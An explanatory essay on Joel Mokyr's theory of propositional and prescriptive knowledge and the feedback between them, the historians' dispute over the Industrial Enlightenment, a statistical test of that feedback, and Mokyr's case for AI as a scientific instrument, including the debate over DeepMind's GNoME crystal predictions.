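# Joel Mokyr's two kinds of useful knowledge, and AI as a tool of science

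## Two kinds of useful knowledge and how each enlarges the other

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He asks why bursts of invention before about 1750 died out, while the one that began in western Europe in the later eighteenth century kept going and became modern economic growth.

An earlier burst of invention, in the fifteenth century, brought movable type, cast iron and much better ships, but incomes hardly moved. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr puts growth before the Industrial Revolution at 0.15 to 0.20% a year, with frequent setbacks, against 1.5% or better afterwards. Incomes take about four centuries to double at the old rate and less than fifty years at the new one. Most of the older growth came from trade and better institutions, not from new techniques. Mokyr finds it easy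 to imagine Europe repeating this pattern around 1800, switching to cotton, wrought iron and stationary steam engines and then making little further progress. So he thinks the famous inventions of the 1760s to 1780s need less explanation than the decades after 1820, when improvements should have petered out but continued.

Mokyr's explanation is that people before 1750 made things well without knowing much about why their methods worked. They practised, in his phrase, "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy".

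### What belongs to Ω and what belongs to λ

Mokyr built his framework in the first chapter of *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr, 2002), a paper drawn partly from that book, goes through the definitions point by point. "Useful knowledge", a term he takes from the economist Simon Kuznets, means knowledge of natural phenomena that people can use to make or do things. Knowledge of law, prices or how to run an office matters to an economy too, but Mokyr leaves it out to concentrate on technology.

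Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge, which he writes as Ω, describes and catalogues nature and its regularities. Prescriptive knowledge, or λ, consists of techniques, which are sets of instructions, much like recipes. He pictures λ as an enormous book of blueprints for everything a society could make, most of them unused at any given time. Some of the instructions are on paper, and some exist only in the heads and hands of the people who follow them.

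The philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a test for telling the two apart. A statement in Ω can be right or wrong, while an action can only succeed or fail. Patent law makes nearly the same distinction, because it covers inventions such as the diesel engine but not discoveries such as the planet Neptune, which existed before anyone found it. A child can learn how to make a cup of tea, which belongs to λ, without ever thinking about the fact that water boils when heated, which belongs to Ω.

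Ω is much broader than science, although Mokyr sometimes describes the two kinds of knowledge as science and technology. He offers those words as rough translations in an interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025). Ω also includes the direction of the trade winds, the way oil reduces friction, the response of a crop to manure, and whatever a potter has noticed about clay. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton ran experiments on water wheels and found that wheels fed from above captured about two-thirds of the water's power, while wheels pushed from below captured about one-third. That finding belongs to Ω because it is a fact about nature, even though it wasn't based on a theory and Smeaton wanted it for building wheels. The improved wheel he later promoted belongs to λ.

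Because Mokyr defines propositional knowledge this broadly, showing that formal science did little for the first cotton mills does not refute him. He holds that in the early Industrial Revolution the practical knowledge of Smeaton, or of the potter Josiah Wedgwood, mattered more to the economy than the chemistry of Lavoisier. But if every observation a craftsman ever made counts as Ω, almost any invention will turn out to rest on some of it, and the claim that techniques depend on propositional knowledge comes close to being true by definition. The claim remains open to evidence because of a further idea, that the *amount* of Ω under a technique varies and that the amount matters.

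### The epistemic base

Each technique rests on a part of Ω, which Mokyr calls the technique's epistemic base. The base can be narrow or wide. At its narrowest, it contains only one fact, that the technique works. Mokyr calls techniques with such a base "singleton techniques", after the mathematical term for a set with one member.

His best example is smallpox vaccination, which he discusses in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Mokyr, 1999). Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that material from cowpox, a mild disease, protects people against smallpox. The discovery was very valuable, but nobody could explain why it worked. Doctors therefore couldn't work out which other diseases might be prevented the same way, or what to use in place of cowpox. No second vaccine followed until the germ theory of disease was accepted, most of a century later. Smallpox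 outbreaks also continued until the end of the nineteenth century because people used the vaccine wrongly.

The case shows fairly well why a technique with a narrow base gets stuck. People who know why something works can tell which parts of the recipe are essential and which they can change, so each improvement takes less effort. They can also apply the principle to other problems. And they waste less effort on things that cannot work. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew enough to avoid it. Mokyr compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor in production, such as a field of a given size. Adding labour to the same field raises the harvest by less and less, and tinkering on the same base likewise improves a technique by less and less. Widening the base makes further tinkering productive again, although Mokyr adds that this too runs into diminishing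 returns for any single technique.

Some techniques never appear by luck, however long people tinker. Every technique has a minimum base of knowledge without which it cannot exist, and for a magnetic resonance scanner that base includes a good deal of twentieth-century physics.

A base can be false. People drained swamps because they believed that bad air caused malaria, and the draining helped. Mokyr uses "knowledge" here to mean a belief that somebody is prepared to act on.

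Mokyr also describes the effect of wider bases in terms of the correlation between the inventions that appear and the inventions a society needs. If the correlation were zero, inventions would appear like random mutations, and only people's choices about which to keep would give them direction. If it were one, researchers could produce any technique society wanted on demand. Mokyr thinks the correlation was close to zero in most fields before 1750 and rose after 1800, but never came near one.

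### Tightness, access costs and competence

How much a society knows matters, but so does whether people believe the knowledge, can get access to it and can carry out the instructions that come from it.

Mokyr uses "tightness" to mean how firmly and how widely people hold a piece of knowledge to be true. A technique whose results anyone can see, such as surgery with anaesthesia, becomes tight without help from theory. When results are slow or hard to see, people rely on the theory behind the technique, and if the theory is weak, they doubt the technique. Sailors in the seventeenth century had good evidence that fresh fruit prevented scurvy, and the Dutch East India Company kept citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope to supply it. But the remedy was forgotten and rediscovered several times because nobody knew what in the fruit prevented the disease. A technique's success can also tighten the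 theory behind it. Campaigns against insects reduced yellow fever and malaria, and those results persuaded people that insects carried the diseases more than any argument did.

Access cost is the effort and expense of finding and using knowledge that another person already has. It includes finding out whether an answer exists, locating it, learning it and checking that it is right. Mokyr defines what a society knows as everything its members know, plus what is in their books and other stores. A fact therefore counts even if only one person knows it, but others can't use it unless they can reach that person. The access cost that matters is the one for whoever can learn the thing most easily. Schrödinger's equations are out of reach for most people but easy for an advanced physics student, so a firm that needs them only has to find such a student. Printing, encyclopaedias and scientists' habit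 of publishing their findings all lowered access costs.

Competence is the skill to carry out instructions. Every recipe leaves out things the cook must already know, such as how much a cup is and how to tell when water is boiling. Mokyr likens the difference between inventing and executing to the difference between composing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata and playing it. When French engineers tried to assemble a steam engine from a drawing by James Watt, the pieces did not always fit.

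The boundary here is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution*, a reply to critics of his book, Mokyr (2007) counts what artisans know as "very much part of" Ω, but he also describes their main contribution as competence. A smith's feel for hot iron seems to be both. In the handbook chapter, he similarly concedes that no sharp line separates a good workman's unwritten tricks from small inventions.

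The same reply contains his neatest example of unused knowledge. The Romans made glass and knew some optics, but they never invented spectacles. Mokyr's partial explanation is that the people who understood lenses did not talk to the people who made things and knew what customers lacked. That is plausible, but an invention that did not happen leaves no records, and the Romans may have missed spectacles for a more ordinary reason. The wheelbarrow also came long after it was feasible, apparently because nobody had thought of it. The Roman case does establish the logical point that a sufficient base makes a technique possible but does not produce it. Mokyr ranks the question of which parts of Ω get turned into techniques among the hardest in economic history.

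### From air pressure to the diesel engine

Mokyr repeatedly uses the steam engine as an example because propositional knowledge (Ω) and prescriptive knowledge (λ) each contributed to the other in its development, and the dates are known.

In 1643 the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli found that the atmosphere has weight. Mokyr recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), that Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump in Germany. Together with the knowledge that steam is evaporated water and shrinks to almost nothing when it cools, these advances made a steam engine conceivable. Cooling steam in a cylinder creates a vacuum under the piston, and the weight of the atmosphere then drives the piston down.

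Denis Papin, who had studied under the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, made a working model, dated to 1707 in the lecture. Thomas Newcomen built a full-sized engine near Dudley Castle in 1712. The connection to Newcomen is the weakest in this sequence, because he worked among blacksmiths rather than scholars. Mokyr describes the idea of an engine as "filtering down" to him.

For the next hundred years engineers improved the steam engine largely by trial and measurement. Smeaton, Watt and Richard Trevithick made it far better without knowing what set the limit on its efficiency. As late as the 1830s the standard engineering books treated it as a machine driven by the pressure of vapour, rather than one that turns heat into work.

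The engine itself prompted the correction. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who had noticed that a high-pressure engine was more efficient than an older model, worked out that efficiency depends on the difference in temperature between the hot and the cold side. In modern notation the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and rejects heat at 30°C can never do better than about 19%; raise the steam to 200°C and the ceiling goes to about 36%. A builder who knows this knows where to look for the next gain. James Joule in England measured the rate at which work and heat convert into each other, and the German physicist Rudolf Clausius reconciled his results with Carnot's. By 1850 there was a new science, thermodynamics.

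Thermodynamics then influenced engine design in turn. The Scottish engineer William Rankine put it into a form that engineers could use, and his student John Elder developed the compound marine engine that eventually drove sailing ships out of business. Rudolf Diesel, a trained engineer, set out to build an engine that would follow Carnot's ideal cycle. He failed because the cycle proved impossible to achieve in a real cylinder. Diesel engines today keep his method of igniting fuel by compressing air, which he had at first regarded as a side issue.

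Mokyr told Aventine that science owes more to the steam engine than the reverse. In his 2002 paper he makes the stronger claim that without a growing epistemic base, steam power would have been useful for a while and then stagnated, as wind and water power did. No one can test this directly. Steam engines improved for a century before Carnot, which shows how much progress was possible on a rather narrow base. Nikolaus Otto, who filed a patent for his four-stroke internal combustion engine in 1876, insisted that he had not read the French paper that used Carnot's principles to prove a four-stroke cycle was best. Mokyr himself reports Otto's denial and warns against presenting the story as a straight line. His case is strongest for Diesel, who started from the theory.

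### Positive feedback

Techniques enlarge Ω in several ways. When a method works and nobody knows why, the prospect of profit attracts clever people to the puzzle. This is how the steam engine led to thermodynamics. New instruments, from the telescope to X-ray crystallography, let scientists observe things they could not see before. And when a technique visibly works, the theory behind it becomes more widely and confidently accepted.

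In the 1999 paper, Mokyr explains the loop by treating the two kinds of knowledge as complements in the economist's sense, meaning that growth in one raises the marginal product of the other (the extra benefit from adding a little more of it). Understanding heat makes an hour of engine design more productive, and having engines to study does the same for an hour spent on the theory of heat. He argues that if the complementarity is strong enough, change can sustain itself. Before 1750 the feedback was mostly negative. Episodes of growth ended when they brought population pressure or provoked guilds and other threatened interests into blocking new methods.

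A pair of equations shows what difference the second link makes. They are a simplification and not Mokyr's own; he writes down no such model in these works. Suppose that each period Ω grows by an amount proportional to λ, and λ by an amount proportional to Ω:

Ω(next) = Ω + a·λ

λ(next) = λ + b·Ω

If a = 0.04, b = 0.01, Ω = 200 and λ = 100, then in the first period Ω gains 4 and λ gains 2. Both grow by 2%, and they continue to grow at that rate forever. If b is 0 instead, which cuts the link from knowledge to technique, λ stays at 100. Ω still gains 4 every period, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling as Ω gets larger.

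| Period | Ω with both links | Growth of Ω | Ω with b = 0 | Growth of Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2% | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 538 | 2% | 400 | 1% |
| 200 | about 10,500 | 2% | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The two worlds are hard to tell apart for the first few periods, which may be why a burst of invention can look like a takeoff to the people living through it. Cutting the other link (a = 0) gives a world of clever craftsmen whose understanding never improves, and λ is then the variable whose growth fades. This resembles Mokyr's picture of the centuries before 1750.

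If both kinds grow at the same long-run rate g, then g·Ω = a·λ and g·λ = b·Ω. Multiplying the two equations gives g² = a·b, so g is the square root of a·b, here the square root of 0.0004, or 2%. Strengthening one link alone therefore raises long-run growth less than proportionately. If a quadruples, so that every technique does four times as much for science, Ω at first grows at 8% a period while λ still grows at 2%. The two rates then converge on 4%, only double the original rate. Doubling both links would give the same long-run rate.

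The equations simplify Mokyr's theory in two important ways. They contain no diminishing returns, so growth never slows while both links hold, whereas Mokyr says in his Nobel lecture only that the loop "possibly diverges". They also treat a and b as constants, but in his history both change. The value of b was close to zero for Roman optics, and it rises when knowledge becomes easier to access and when people who know things start talking to people who make things. Mokyr credits the Industrial Enlightenment, his name for the eighteenth-century movement that tied natural knowledge to practical production, with raising both a and b. His evidence for the loop is a set of case histories, such as that of the steam engine, which he himself calls "anecdotes". Researchers have only recently tried to test the loop with statistics.

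## The Industrial Enlightenment and the dispute over its role

Mokyr traces the change in the feedback loop to an idea that the English philosopher Francis Bacon promoted in the early seventeenth century. Bacon wanted people to study nature systematically, spread what they learned and use it to make life better. By the eighteenth century many educated Europeans shared this Baconian programme and had built institutions to carry it out, in a movement known as the Industrial Enlightenment. It was the part of the wider Enlightenment that applied reason to useful knowledge rather than to politics and law, as Nuvolari (2026) explains in *Innovation as economic history*.

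The new institutions lowered access costs. Lecturers in Britain were teaching Newtonian science by the early 1700s. Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* came out in France between 1751 and 1772. The Society of Arts, founded in 1754, gave small prizes to inventors who had no patent. In his 2007 reply to critics, Mokyr argues that knowledge had to pass between the savants, who studied nature, and the *fabricants*, who made things, because otherwise radical inventions would not appear. He argues that it also had to pass from one artisan to another, so that people could debug an invention, adapt it and make it pay.

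Scholars also began to choose more practical questions. Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of the age, worked on ship design and the buckling of beams. In 1735 Colin MacLaurin used classical geometry to measure the molasses in irregular barrels. In 1786 three French scientists established that carbon content determines the properties of steel, and the revolutionary government later distributed 15,000 copies of their pamphlet on steelmaking.

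Mokyr admits that the practical returns were poor for a long time. Apart from the lightning rod, the study of electricity did little for the economy before the telegraph of the late 1830s, and he doubts that the many books on scientific farming raised harvests in the short run. He finds it astonishing that the belief in useful knowledge survived so little success. Savants and makers were also not yet working fully together by the end of the eighteenth century. Mokyr cites the physicist Count Rumford, who complained in 1799 that no two classes of men were more separate than philosophers and manufacturers. Mokyr takes the complaint as a sign that enlightened people wanted to remove the barrier, but it is also evidence that the barrier still existed.

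The Enlightenment also weakened the groups that had blocked new methods in the past, because its writers attacked guild privileges and trade monopolies. Mokyr concedes that *The Gifts of Athena* underemphasised this effect. In his argument, the old negative feedback faded because these groups lost power, and the positive feedback came from lower access costs.

### Why Britain led

France and the Netherlands had an Enlightenment too, so the movement may explain why industry took off in eighteenth-century western Europe but not why Britain came first. Mokyr took up that problem in *The Enlightened Economy* (2009). According to Nuvolari, he argues there that the British Enlightenment was more practical than the French one, and that Britain's advantage was in improving inventions rather than in having more of the radical ones. But in the 2007 reply Mokyr warns against exaggerating the contrast,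 since France had plenty of practical savants.

Mokyr has put more weight on craftsmen over time. In his 2019 lecture *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, he argues that Britain's engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights were better than any others on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and that they turned inventors' plans into working machines. He attributes their skill to apprenticeship; ordinary schooling cannot explain it, because British literacy was mediocre by European standards. Guilds regulated training closely on the Continent, but in England, he says in Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), a boy could look around for the master who suited him best, and competition between masters improved the teaching. Foreigners who wanted a sophisticated machine hired an English engineer to run it, and Parliament tried and failed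 to stop such men from emigrating.

In Mokyr's terms, British workers had more competence. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes the timing of the Industrial Revolution to propositional knowledge (Ω) and its location mostly to competence.

### The case for the artisans

Some historians would give artisans the main credit for the timing as well. In the 2007 exchange in *History of Science*, Maxine Berg stressed what artisans knew and how they carried it around Europe. Liliane Hilaire-Pérez pointed to inventive craftsmen inside the French guilds and argued that Mokyr had described communication among too small an elite. Both suggested that an "economy of imitation", in which craftsmen copied and varied one another's work, could keep improving by itself, which would mean that the loop did not depend on savants.

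*Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* (Ó Gráda, 2014) reviews a book by the historian Margaret Jacob, who puts applied science at the centre of the story. Cormac Ó Gráda, an Irish economic historian who has often written with Mokyr, gathers strong evidence for the role of artisans. He lists leading inventors of modest, artisanal origins, among them Richard Arkwright and James Hargreaves in cotton spinning and Henry Maudslay in machine tools. He also cites a database, which Mokyr helped to compile, of 759 lesser figures who improved existing inventions. Fewer than a quarter had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society. The societies were small and closed. The Lunar Society of Birmingham, where the manufacturer Matthew Boulton and James Watt met men of science, never had more than about a dozen members and left out even the most gifted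 employees of Boulton and Watt's firm. The two men guarded their useful knowledge so closely that the farming writer Arthur Young could not find out what wages Birmingham paid.

Mokyr replied that artisans had been around for centuries, so if an industrial revolution needed only enlightened craftsmen, it could have happened much earlier. Artisans had also travelled and spread their skills in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries without starting one, and southern and eastern Asia had superb craftsmen but little technical change. He thinks artisans make a series of small improvements and then settle into a new routine unless outsiders keep supplying new knowledge. He also cited a figure from Hilaire-Pérez's own research on the silk weavers of Lyon, fewer than 1% of whom used the Falcon loom thirty years after its invention.

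He conceded that many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience, and that his account of communication may have been too narrow.

The reply works well against anyone who assumes that artisans' skill stayed constant, but less well if British artisans had become unusually good by 1750, as Mokyr himself now argues. Their greater skill could then, in principle, explain the new result. Mokyr's remaining defence is that better craftsmen without new knowledge would still have run into diminishing returns. Inventors' biographies cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about the feedback loop between the two kinds of knowledge.

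### High wages, cheap coal and immature science

Robert Allen, another economic historian, starts from incentives. He argues that labour was expensive and coal was cheap in Britain compared with much of the Continent, so a machine that saved labour by burning coal could pay for itself in Britain and lose money in France, even if engineers in both countries understood it equally well. He supports this with comparative wages, fuel prices and estimates of what key techniques cost to run in different countries. He traces the high wages to Britain's success in overseas trade, helped by its navy and empire. His account explains why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain without assuming any difference in knowledge, and why foreigners took so long to adopt machines they could easily have copied.

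Mokyr answers, in his Conversations with Tyler interview, that British wages were high because British workers produced more. If an employer pays a third more and gets a third more work, the work costs him the same, so he has no extra reason to replace labour. Nuvolari reports that Mokyr and his co-authors also found that industry often began in English counties with low wages and plenty of skilled mechanics. Nuvolari expects historians to eventually treat the two explanations as complementary, with Mokyr's covering the ability to invent and Allen's covering the reasons to adopt inventions.

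Other critics hold that eighteenth-century science was too immature to help industry much. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the textile machines used no principle that would have puzzled Archimedes. Watt's engine owed more to science, but water still supplied most of Britain's power in 1800. Figures that Ó Gráda reproduces give steam 35,000 of the country's 170,000 horsepower that year, against 120,000 for water, and steam only drew level around 1830. France was ahead in applied science in 1800 but still fell behind in industry, which Ó Gráda attributes to a shortage of mechanics. He also objects to the timing, because English income per head was already rising slowly in the early seventeenth century, before the Enlightenment could have had any effect. He accepts that science drove the second wave of industrialisation, in the later nineteenth century.

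A historian's position in this dispute depends largely on which industry they have in mind. Ó Gráda (2016), the published version of the review, links the belief in untrained artisans to a focus on textiles and the belief in science to a focus on steam. Mokyr can accept much of this because Ω is broader than science. But his claim fails if techniques drew nothing useful from any form of Ω before the nineteenth century.

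### Koschnick's statistical test

The economist Gregory Clark complained that *The Enlightened Economy* went back to a "casual mode of history" that nobody could test. Julius Koschnick of the University of Southern Denmark has since tested the feedback loop statistically in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026). Koschnick uses 285,985 titles printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, and short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. Titles in that period averaged about 55 words and worked as abstracts. An algebra book of 1728, for example, promised on its cover that readers could learn to solve equations "without a master".

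Koschnick assigned physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias to propositional knowledge (Ω), and technical works on trades and farming, navigation, scientific instruments and patents to prescriptive knowledge (λ). Ω contains 6,266 titles and λ contains 4,784, together a small part of the whole catalogue.

A language model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings get similar lists. Koschnick adapted the model from one that other researchers had trained mainly on pre-1800 texts, because a model of modern English might not link "fire engine" to steam engines. He then computed two scores.

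- **Innovation.** This is a title's similarity to the closest titles in its field over the next 20 years, divided by its similarity to the closest earlier titles. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.5, the score would be 1.2. A score above 1 means that the field moved towards the title.
- **Spillover.** For a technical book, this is its similarity to the Ω titles of the previous 20 years, divided by the similarity of its closest technical predecessors to those same Ω titles. A score above 1 means that the book drew more on Ω than its predecessors had. For a book in Ω the calculation runs the other way.

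Koschnick asked whether titles with higher spillover scores also had higher innovation scores, after allowing for differences between subjects and between years. Mokyr wrote of the Industrial Enlightenment "eventually tipping the balance of the feedback mechanism from negative to positive". If he was right, the link should be absent or negative at first and positive by about 1750.

| Period | Innovation in λ when spillovers from Ω double | Innovation in Ω when spillovers from λ double |
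|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | lower | no clear change |
| 1720–1739 | link begins to turn positive | no clear change |
| 1740–1759 | about 9% higher | about 9.5% higher |
| 1760–1779 | 10.6% higher | 8.3% higher |

The timing fits Mokyr's account well. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because a doubling of spillovers is a very large difference between two books. At the 1760–1779 rates, a 10% rise in spillovers goes with about 1.4% more innovation in λ and about 1.1% more in Ω.

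The most surprising result is that, before 1720, technical works that borrowed more from Ω were less innovative than the others. Koschnick suggests that this was because much of the available theory was wrong. For example, the doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but real pumps fail above about ten metres. Other titles described things that worked but could never be profitable, such as a burning glass for melting metal.

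For patents alone, the link with Ω was neutral until 1760 and then turned positive. In 1760–1779, a doubling of spillovers was associated with 9.4% more innovation. The link was strongest in engines, food, glass, metallurgy, mining, pottery and ships. Koschnick found no significant link in textiles, which matches Mokyr's 2007 concession. This is a large exception, since textiles made up about half of British industrial output.

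A general change in writing style could produce the same pattern, so Koschnick repeated the analysis with subjects that should have had no effect, including drama, poetry and prophecies, and found no rising link. He then tried all 44 of the catalogue's other subjects. For 1760–1779, none had as strong a link as Ω and λ had with each other. For 1740–1759, one did, from medicine to Ω, but medicine is itself knowledge of nature. He had left out the life sciences because he did not expect them to bear on mechanical trades. He also had an AI model rewrite every title in plain language, and the later positive links remained.

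The scores are very noisy. The innovation score has a raw correlation of only 0.02 with how often later sources cited a patent of 1720–1799, and 0.07 with the number of editions a book went through. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation. Koschnick notes in defence that modern measures also agree poorly, with a correlation of 0.11 between the citations and market value of present-day patents. Random noise would normally hide a link rather than create one. An error that pushed both scores in the same direction would be a worse problem, and one could arise because the same model produces both scores from the same title. The comparisons with other subjects make such an error less likely but cannot exclude it.

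Koschnick also stresses that these are associations. An able author may read widely and write influential books even if the reading did not make them influential.

### How the results bear on the rival accounts

The results count most clearly against the view that science was too immature to matter. That view looks right for textiles and for the years before 1720, but if the scores measure roughly what Koschnick intends, it looks wrong for a broad group of other industries from the 1740s onward.

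The evidence on artisans is more mixed. Among people who published technical works in 1740–1779, fellows of the Royal Society had spillover scores about 9% higher than other authors, and members of the Society of Arts about 13% higher. Engineers showed such a difference only when Koschnick extended the period to 1800. The results for the two societies support Mokyr's emphasis on places where savants and makers met. But the data omit craftsmen who taught apprentices at the bench and published nothing, as well as inventions that their owners kept secret. Berg and Hilaire-Pérez were writing largely about such knowledge. They could also point out that the link from λ to Ω is nearly as strong as the reverse, so learned authors were gaining from practical knowledge.

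The study does not test Allen's theory. It contains no data on wages or coal prices, and it has no French or Dutch catalogue to compare with the English one, so it cannot show why Britain led. Koschnick regards explanations based on prices and resources as compatible with his own.

The test also ends before the decades that Mokyr most wants to explain, which come after 1820. The innovation score needs 20 years of later titles, so it stops around 1780. Koschnick has evidence that each kind of knowledge was helping the other by the middle of the eighteenth century. He did not measure how much knowledge each produced, or whether the exchange was strong enough to keep incomes growing.

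## Mokyr's case for AI as a scientific instrument

Mokyr believes that the exchange between science and technique is still strong enough to keep incomes growing, and that AI will make it stronger. He argued this in an interview on 6 December 2025 (the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, 2025) and in his Nobel lecture two days later.

New instruments are techniques, so they belong to λ. They have often opened up whole fields of science, which belong to Ω. Mokyr regards AI as a new instrument, so it should help scientists enlarge Ω, and a larger Ω should lead to better techniques. In the equations in the first section, which are not his, he expects a, the strength of the link from λ to Ω, to rise.

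### Telescopes, microscopes and X-rays

Artisans built the first telescopes. Galileo pointed one at Jupiter and found moons that nobody could have discovered with the naked eye. Mokyr puts the vacuum pump, which led to the steam engine, in the same group of seventeenth-century instruments.

The microscope took longer to prove useful. Early lenses split light into colours and blurred the image. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, father of the surgeon Joseph Lister, produced a lens that corrected both faults, and scientists could then see cells and bacteria clearly. Mokyr credits the lens with leading to "arguably the most welfare enhancing discovery in history", that germs cause disease. Germ theory also finally gave vaccination a wider epistemic base. But the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had already seen bacteria in the 1670s, and doctors accepted germ theory only decades after Lister's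 lens. The better lens made the discovery possible but was not enough to produce it, much as Roman glass made spectacles possible long before anyone made them.

X-ray crystallography came out of physics rather than a workshop. The regular rows of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which scientists can work out where the atoms are. Max von Laue won the Nobel prize for this work in 1914, and William Henry Bragg shared the next year's prize with his 25-year-old son. Mokyr counts more than 20 Nobel prizes that owe something to the method. Its most famous success was in 1953, when Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work helped to reveal the structure of DNA.

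The printed lecture, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, adds the laser to Mokyr's examples of scientific instruments. Physicists used lasers in 2015 to confirm that gravitational waves exist, and other scientists use them to map archaeological sites and analyse rocks on Mars. The laser may be a better precedent for AI than the telescope because it serves many unrelated fields.

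Mokyr lists only instruments that succeeded, not ones that taught scientists little, so his cases show that an instrument can start a wave of science but not how often that happens. Koschnick's statistics help only a little in estimating how often, because he did not separate books on instruments from the rest of λ.

### Gordon and the rising cost of drugs

Robert Gordon, an economist at Mokyr's university, is the best-known opponent of this optimism. According to Mokyr, Gordon thinks that inventors have already made most of the easy inventions, that future ones will cost more and change less, and that ageing populations and public debt will slow growth further. The economist Luigi Zingales, who interviewed Mokyr in November 2026 for the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn’t*, recalled that Mokyr and Gordon had argued about this at a New York conference in about 2013.

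Mokyr accepts that most sources of growth have diminishing returns. When two countries open up trade, the first gains are large and later ones shrink towards zero. Investment and better institutions have the same limit, which he calls the "curse of concavity". The dispute is over whether technology has it too, and he shows his audience some evidence that it does.

The evidence is Eroom's law, which is named by spelling "Moore" backwards because new drugs became more expensive over decades in which computer chips became cheaper and better. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950, according to *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a summary by the Shanghai business school CEIBS of a lecture Mokyr gave there. At that rate, a drug costs about a hundred times as much to develop after sixty years.

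Mokyr replies that science builds taller ladders, so advances that were once out of reach become easy. He adds that the best advances may be among the hardest to reach, and that the range of possible advances is still growing. He also suggests that young firms keep innovation going when older firms slow down.

Drug research is an awkward case for this reply because the cost per drug has risen since 1950 even though biologists have gained better tools and knowledge, including the structure of DNA, detailed pictures of proteins and the ability to edit genes. Some of the increase probably reflects stricter safety rules and larger trials rather than a shortage of ideas. Mokyr could also answer that drugs are only one industry, and that he has always expected diminishing returns within a single technique. His optimism then depends on new fields opening up at least as fast as old ones become less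 productive. That may well be happening, but he offers no measure of it.

On the podcast, Mokyr said that history provides no evidence that people will ever run out of ideas. This doesn't quite answer Gordon, who by Mokyr's own account expects inventions to become costlier and less important, not to stop.

### What sort of instrument is AI?

Much of the AI that scientists use works on data and texts that people have already collected, whereas a telescope brings in light that nobody has seen before. In the lecture, Mokyr himself calls AI a "fabulous RA", or research assistant, and he showed a paragraph that ChatGPT had written in under 20 seconds in praise of AI assistants. An assistant saves valuable time, but that is different from providing new observations, as Galileo's telescope did.

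Zingales's co-host, Bethany McLean, raised a similar doubt, asking whether the forecast would change if AI mainly repeated what people already know. Mokyr answered that much innovation consists of combining existing ideas, and that people can only combine ideas they know about. Easier access to knowledge makes combining ideas easier.

This second route from AI to growth works by lowering access costs. A system with information on both optics and what customers lacked might have led the Romans to invent spectacles. Lower access costs should strengthen both the link from Ω to λ and the reverse link, so under the two equations they would raise long-run growth more than better instruments alone.

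The access cost of knowledge includes checking it as well as finding it. Xinhua's *科学与健康丨从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (August 2026) reported that a literature review that once took half a year of reading now takes a few hours. It also quotes the computer scientist Li Guojie, who warns that AI produces huge numbers of plausible hypotheses, most of which nobody can verify. If he is right, AI may make it harder to know which ideas to believe, even as it makes them easier to find.

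AI can also help design the equipment. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a system that writes computer code for a whole family of related experiments, instead of one blueprint at a time. Physicists can read the code and see the principle behind it. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that several of the designs produce the intended quantum states, some through previously unknown arrangements. Designing experiments this way is closer to what Lister did with his lens than searching the literature is, although someone still has to build the apparatus and look at the results.

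AI companies often claim more for AI than Mokyr does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 AI agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, such companies present their systems as discoverers, not as tools like a microscope. Some people object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. If the companies are right, Mokyr's precedents may understate what AI can do, because earlier instruments such as the telescope did not choose what to observe.

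### The 2.2 million crystals

Mokyr's example from materials science is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that he says "has identified 2.2 million new crystal structures". These structures are predictions, so "identified" is somewhat too strong.

The DeepMind team published the 2.2 million structures in *Nature* in November 2023. It used machine learning to propose arrangements of atoms and a standard quantum-mechanical calculation to estimate the energy of each. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same elements has a lower energy. The 2.2 million structures passed this test against the compounds in earlier databases. Many fail when the test also includes the other new structures, and the team listed about 385,000 as stable.

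Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the lists in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their main objection is that the calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero, at which each kind of atom can occupy its own positions in the crystal. At the temperatures where chemists make these compounds, similar atoms mix. Terbium and samarium, for example, have the same charge and almost the same size. GNoME's database contains a crystal with the two in separate positions, but in a real sample they would almost certainly share positions, and the result would be a variant of a known crystal type.

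Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten of the 385,000 entries at random and found that every one was based on a known structure. They also counted nearly 42,000 entries, about 11% of the list, containing highly radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. Still, they liked the general approach and were impressed that it could find new compositions within a complicated family of alloys. DeepMind told a reporter that it stood by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic.

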